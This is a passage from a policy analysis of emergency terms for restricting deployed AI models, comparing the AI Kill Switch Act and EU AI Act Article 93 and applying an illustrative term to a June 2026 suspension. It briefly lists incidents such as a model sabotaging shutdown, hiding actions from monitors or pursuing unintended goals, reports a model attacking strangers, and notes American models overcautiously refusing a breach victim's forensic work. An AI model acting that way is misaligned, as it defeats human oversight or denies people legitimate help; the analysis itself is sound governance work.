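In their August letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the five Democratic senators asked the administration for most of what an emergency term would contain. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) wanted the government to settle who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse.

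Neither the senators nor Bailey drafted a clause, but negotiators could draw on the wording of a bill before Congress and an article of the EU's AI Act. Both deal with restricting a deployed model, and a voluntary clause would have to settle the same practical points. Both also rest on legal force that a memorandum lacks, so they are not evidence that a developer would accept similar terms voluntarily.

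### The AI Kill Switch Act and Article 93

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would administer the requirements through CISA. The homeland security secretary could order a developer to act after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the action would have to be proportionate to the incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's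 *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
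- the developer or operator loses control, meaning that the model pursues a goal neither of them intended.

The event must happen outside structured testing. A newly discovered jailbreak is therefore not on the list, unless officials stretch "loss of control" to cover a criminal who has already used one. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Congressman Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the Hugging Face breach, but it may cover neither. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 flaw in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach also began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", and that a model that has broken out is no longer in one.

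The revenue threshold creates another gap, because a developer is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June because it had earned nothing in 2025. CISA could close this gap when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, when it would otherwise lapse. He joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

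In Europe, the Commission has had a comparable power since 2 August 2026. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These requests are not voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The best idea to borrow is the structured dialogue that the Commission's AI Office may hold with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The standard of evidence is also worth copying. The Commission can ask for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".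 The article does not attach this condition to withdrawal, which is more drastic, but a negotiator should attach it to both.

### Starting the clock

**Trigger.** The bill's trigger comes too late for a jailbreak, since officials would have to wait for an incident. A clause that any new jailbreak could trigger would be too broad, because testers find them constantly. A sensible trigger would be a method that works on the released model and gives users a dangerous ability they could not get from other available tools. This borrows the idea of capability gain from Anthropic's severity scale. The trigger should also cover a model's own conduct, since nobody had jailbroken Mythos 5 when it attacked strangers in July. It should apply regardless of who found the problem.

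A brief measure can reasonably require less evidence than a long one. A credible written report could justify tightening a classifier for a weekend, but someone other than the report's author should reproduce the result before the developer suspends a model for weeks. The report should include the prompts, the answers, the version tested and a comparison with other models. Anthropic says it got only a verbal account in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the government throughout and would let no restriction continue without an independently validated finding and a written decision.

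Each side needs a duty officer who answers at any hour and a named person, usually someone else, who can make the decision. A request could count as delivered once it reaches the duty officer, which would have removed any reason to argue about whether Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat.

The bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow for a jailbreak on a public forum. An emergency term needs a shorter deadline, but one much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it got in June. Rasser proposes an emergency review within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order and a full written decision within 30 days. He expects the objection that nobody can properly review a frontier model in three days, and replies that reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against their pre-release test results. This is convincing for a jailbreak of a model the institute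 knows well, but less so for a new kind of misbehaviour, where the earlier results may not help.

The request should follow a fixed form. When the Commission asks a provider for information, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*. A voluntary request could cite a clause of the memorandum instead of a law.

### What to restrict, and for whom

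The bill has a good list of graduated measures for CISA to consider. A developer could slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move any operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Anthropic already does something similar when Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Bailey would attach a predefined action to each level of severity. Rasser's version runs from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, through narrower access and more logging, to an emergency order for an acute threat to national security. Fixed steps would make the response more predictable, but the parties would then argue about the severity score. In June, Anthropic would have scored the Amazon finding near the bottom of any scale, and some officials would have put it near the top. Letting the developer offer a milder measure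 that works equally well could ease this problem. The developer knows its product best, and the institute can check whether the substitute blocks the reported method.

**Foreign users.** The term should restrict accounts, features or patterns of use and avoid rules based on nationality, which a developer can't see. The senators asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who pose no risk. The University of Surrey publicised a paper recommending that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would be worth having because a developer can't promise foreign customers anything that its own government may later forbid.

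Cutting off some customers may be more dangerous than leaving them connected. According to the senators' letter, the victim of the Hugging Face breach had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models kept refusing to help. Overcautious safeguards caused that problem, but a suspension would leave defenders in the same position. The parties could agree in advance on a list of hospitals, utilities and security teams that would keep their access, or at least get a warning and a working substitute. A stolen password from an exempt hospital would then be much more valuable to an attacker, so exempt accounts would need closer monitoring. The government would also have to publish its criteria for the list, which it did not do when it approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

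### How the restriction ends

A voluntary restriction should lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it with a written finding. The bill contains no expiry date. A developer could petition the secretary within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left undecided would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Rasser instead prefers that orders lapse if the government misses a deadline.

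Rasser's default suits a voluntary clause much better, because few developers would sign one that lets officials keep a product offline by not answering. But a small institute might miss a deadline during a real emergency and let a justified restriction lapse. Allowing one short extension would reduce that risk.

Someone other than the developer should then test the repair, using the original method and variations on it. Anthropic could hardly object in principle, since Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June, two days before the order (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The tester also needs a deadline, or a developer with a finished repair could wait indefinitely.

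The pass mark is harder to write. A model could pass if the reported method and its close variants fail nearly every time, and the testers find no easier method in an agreed number of hours. A rule that nobody can jailbreak the model would be too strict, because no current model would pass. The parties have to set the required failure rate and the number of hours before the retest, when neither knows the result. In June, the Commerce Department let some customers return to Mythos 5 after finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Cyber Security News (2026), but no other developer could work out from this phrase what would be enough.

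Finally, an emergency term should require a public record, made in two stages. A short notice within a day could state that a restriction exists, who asked for it and which services it affects, without describing the flaw. A fuller account could follow once the developer has fixed the flaw. Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing the nature of the threat and the steps needed to deal with it. The bill would require the secretary to report each order to Congress, but would exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information requests. The record should include requests that a developer refuses, since outsiders have almost no other way to learn about them.

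### The case for using the testers

The institutes are not necessarily the right bodies to make these requests, and hardly anyone has proposed giving them that role through their agreements. Rasser comes closest, but he wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency with emergency powers, not to add a clause to its present agreements. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call CAISI the government's "deepest repository of AI expertise" and its best chance of keeping a cooperative relationship with developers. They use this to argue for voluntary reviews before release, but much of the same reasoning applies to models already in service.

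The institutes have working contacts from the 2025 repairs, so a warning would reach someone who understood it. An official who has never dealt with the developer may lose hours finding the right person.

The institutes also know the models, sometimes with the safeguards off, and can compare what a jailbreak yields with what other models offer. Officials in June seem either to have had great trouble making this comparison or never to have made it. Much of the relevant evidence is secret or commercially sensitive, and the institutes have arrangements for handling both. A detailed jailbreak report also gives instructions for an attack, which is a good reason not to send it by ordinary email.

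Lastly, the institute can retest the repair. If another office asks for the restriction without consulting the institute, that office may have no way to judge when the danger has passed.

### The case against, and some replies

**Developers may give less access.** CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says each company decides what access to give, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that companies can also stop taking part whenever they like. A developer that feared losing its main product could send the testers fewer models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly worry that, after the government's improvised action in June, an executive who finds dangerous biological abilities in a new model may hesitate to tell officials.

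The best reply is that developers in the United States already run this risk. Anthropic lost its models for 18 days, though CAISI made no known request. A developer that withholds its next model from CAISI could still face an export order, and fewer government experts could confirm that a reported flaw is minor. A clause requiring written evidence would make cooperation safer than it is now. The objection is stronger in Britain, which has no comparable order, so a developer could avoid most of the risk by staying out of the testing programme.

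**Developers may start to see scientific findings as threats.** At present, a tester can tell an engineer about a weakness, and the engineer can admit that it looks bad. If the same tester could also request a suspension, the engineer would probably consult a lawyer first. The institute's staff might also play down a finding to avoid a dispute, or exaggerate one to justify a request. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that a finding can be unwelcome even without a suspension request, because a company that knows about a risk and does nothing may face a negligence claim.

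It would help to treat a message as a restriction request only if a named official signed it and cited the emergency term, and to treat everything else as technical advice. The institute could also write up its assessment before anyone discusses a remedy. These steps would not completely remove developers' suspicion, because they would still know that a bad assessment can lead to a restriction request.

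**The institute lacks authority.** It can make a request without legal power, but a developer may refuse if it expects no consequences. A Just Security article on Trump's executive order argues that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Rasser more usefully treats the evaluator and the authority to act on its findings as two separate problems. He argues that a government without legal authority resorts to tools that don't fit the problem, and that without a credible evaluator its remedies are no longer based on the evidence.

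**Confidential requests escape review.** An institute could persuade a developer to cut off a group of users without those users or a court learning of the request. The senators' concern about how officials record informal demands applies here as much as to a phone call from the White House. The reply is that testers are more likely to leave a written record than a cabinet secretary on the phone, and an emergency term could require one. But without the public notice described above, the objection stands, because a record that outsiders can't see does little for users who have lost service.

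#### Splitting the job

Most of these objections weaken if the institute verifies the evidence and retests the repair, while another office makes the request. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) describe a similar division of labour for unreleased models. CAISI would test a model and pass worrying results to CISA, which could then help likely victims prepare. They warn that CISA would have to protect the information carefully, or developers would decide that cooperation leads to leaks.

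Ritchie proposes a separate regulator for Britain, with strict limits on what UK AISI may share with it. He points out that companies already trust the institute not to pass secrets to existing regulators. But in an emergency, the institute's finding has to reach the office that makes the request, which conflicts with those limits. A workable compromise is to let the institute send that office one document, a short assessment of the reported danger, and give the developer a copy at the same time. The institute would not share anything else it knows about the model with that office.

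The split adds some delay, and the requesting office might ignore an assessment it disliked. The term could therefore require a signed assessment before that office asks for anything beyond a brief measure. In the United States, the testers and the requesting office would also have to be separate in practice. If the White House directs both CAISI's staff and that office, a developer has little reason to believe the testers reached their view independently.

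On balance, the split looks better than having either the institute or officials act alone. The institute would risk losing its access by making requests it cannot enforce. Officials would repeat the weakest part of the June episode, in which nobody has shown that the government checked the evidence with its own experts before acting.

### When the tester is foreign

UK AISI would be asking American companies to restrict American products. A worldwide suspension would cut off customers in the United States at a foreign government's request, and few companies would agree to that without first consulting the US government.

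A restriction covering only British users would be easier to accept but would often achieve little. Ritchie discusses the objection that banning a model in Britain would not keep out a virus designed with it elsewhere. Similarly, an attacker abroad could still use the model to hack a British hospital. A national restriction makes more sense when the model harms its users, as when a chatbot behaves sexually towards children.

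UK AISI also has more to lose than CAISI. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes a Commons committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI. ITPro could not confirm why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). There is no evidence that this was a punishment for the institute's report on Mythos 5 a month earlier, and the White House's wish to test first is a more likely explanation. But if an institute can't tell why it lost access, it can't judge whether its next unwelcome request will have the same result. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that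 the institute would keep its access before release, but this depends on Washington and the companies continuing to agree.

UK AISI would therefore do better to send its evidence to the developer and CAISI at the same time and let an American office make any request. It would need the developer's advance permission to share anything confidential. Rasser proposes that allied governments start by recognising each other's security evaluations. Under such an arrangement, CAISI could confirm a British finding without repeating all the work.

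This route depends on American officials wanting to act, and in June those officials cut Britain off. In such a dispute, a foreign institute could offer a valuable second opinion. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before launch and had no part in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, so either side would have found it hard to dismiss its view of the Amazon report.

### An illustrative term applied to June 2026

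The term in the table is the author's illustration. No government or developer has proposed it, and the numbers of hours are debatable. It divides the roles, so CAISI verifies the evidence and a named official at another office makes the request. The table assumes the request went out at 6 pm on Thursday 11 June, after Andy Jassy of Amazon spoke to the treasury secretary, though the hour of that conversation is not public.

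| Deadline under the term | Date | What the term requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 June, 6 pm | Written request to Anthropic's duty officer, with the Amazon report attached | Officials discussed the finding with Amazon |
| 1 hour | 11 June, 7 pm | Anthropic confirms receipt and names a decision-maker | No reported government contact with Anthropic until Friday |
| 12 hours | 12 June, 6 am | Anthropic applies the mildest measure that blocks the method, or explains in writing why not | Officials asked for both models to come down, early on Friday or at 1 pm |
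| 72 hours | 14 June, 6 pm | CAISI gives both sides a written assessment | Both models had been offline since Friday night |
| 7 days | 18 June, 6 pm | The measure lapses unless CAISI's assessment supports renewal | Talks continued after an impasse |
| 3 working days after a repair | Unknown | CAISI completes its retest | CAISI tested the new safeguards on an undisclosed date |
| 1 day after a pass | Unknown | Full service resumes | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
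| 30 days after service resumes | 31 July, if service resumed on 1 July | The government and Anthropic publish an account | The government published no full account |

By 6 am on Friday, Anthropic could have set its classifiers to catch more requests like the one in the report and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. Many programmers would have used an older model for some of their debugging that weekend, which would have hindered their work, but much less than losing Fable 5 altogether. Mythos 5 would probably have stayed in service for its invited customers, since the report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

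CAISI's assessment on Sunday would have determined the response. Anthropic later reported that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. If CAISI had reached the same conclusion, the parties could have agreed on a narrow repair, and Fable 5 could have stayed online. If CAISI had found that the method led to much more dangerous attacks, the official could have asked for a suspension, with exemptions for hospitals and network defenders. Either way, Anthropic would have known what evidence it had to answer and which test would end the restriction, and nobody would have had to check customers' nationalities.

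Some emergency procedures would not have shortened the outage. The suspension lasted 18 days, and Rasser allows 30 for a written decision, so his scheme would have helped only if the temporary order had been milder. Assuming officials could have found a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, Anthropic would have had until 5:21 pm on 14 June to petition and might have waited until 19 June for an answer, with both models still offline.

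The illustrative term has weaknesses. CAISI has about 30 staff, by Rasser's count, and would have had to spend its weekend on one report. If it had missed the Sunday deadline, officials would have had a mild measure and no assessment. The twelve-hour step also relies on Anthropic taking seriously a finding that it considered minor. The company could have sent a written explanation just before the twelve hours ran out and changed nothing.

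The term would have been little use if officials were really worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, because a tighter classifier on Fable 5 would not address that. They would have needed to ask Anthropic to close particular accounts, and to support the request with evidence they might not have wanted to share. And if officials insisted, as press accounts suggest, on safeguards that nobody could bypass, they would not have accepted any realistic pass mark.

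Above all, Lutnick could still have sent his letter, because a memorandum can't take away a power that Congress has given the commerce secretary. The letter reached Anthropic about 23 hours after the illustrative request, two days before CAISI's assessment would have been due. The government could have promised to use the emergency term first and to explain in writing if it did not, but officials who believed they were facing a national security threat on a Friday afternoon might well have broken that promise.
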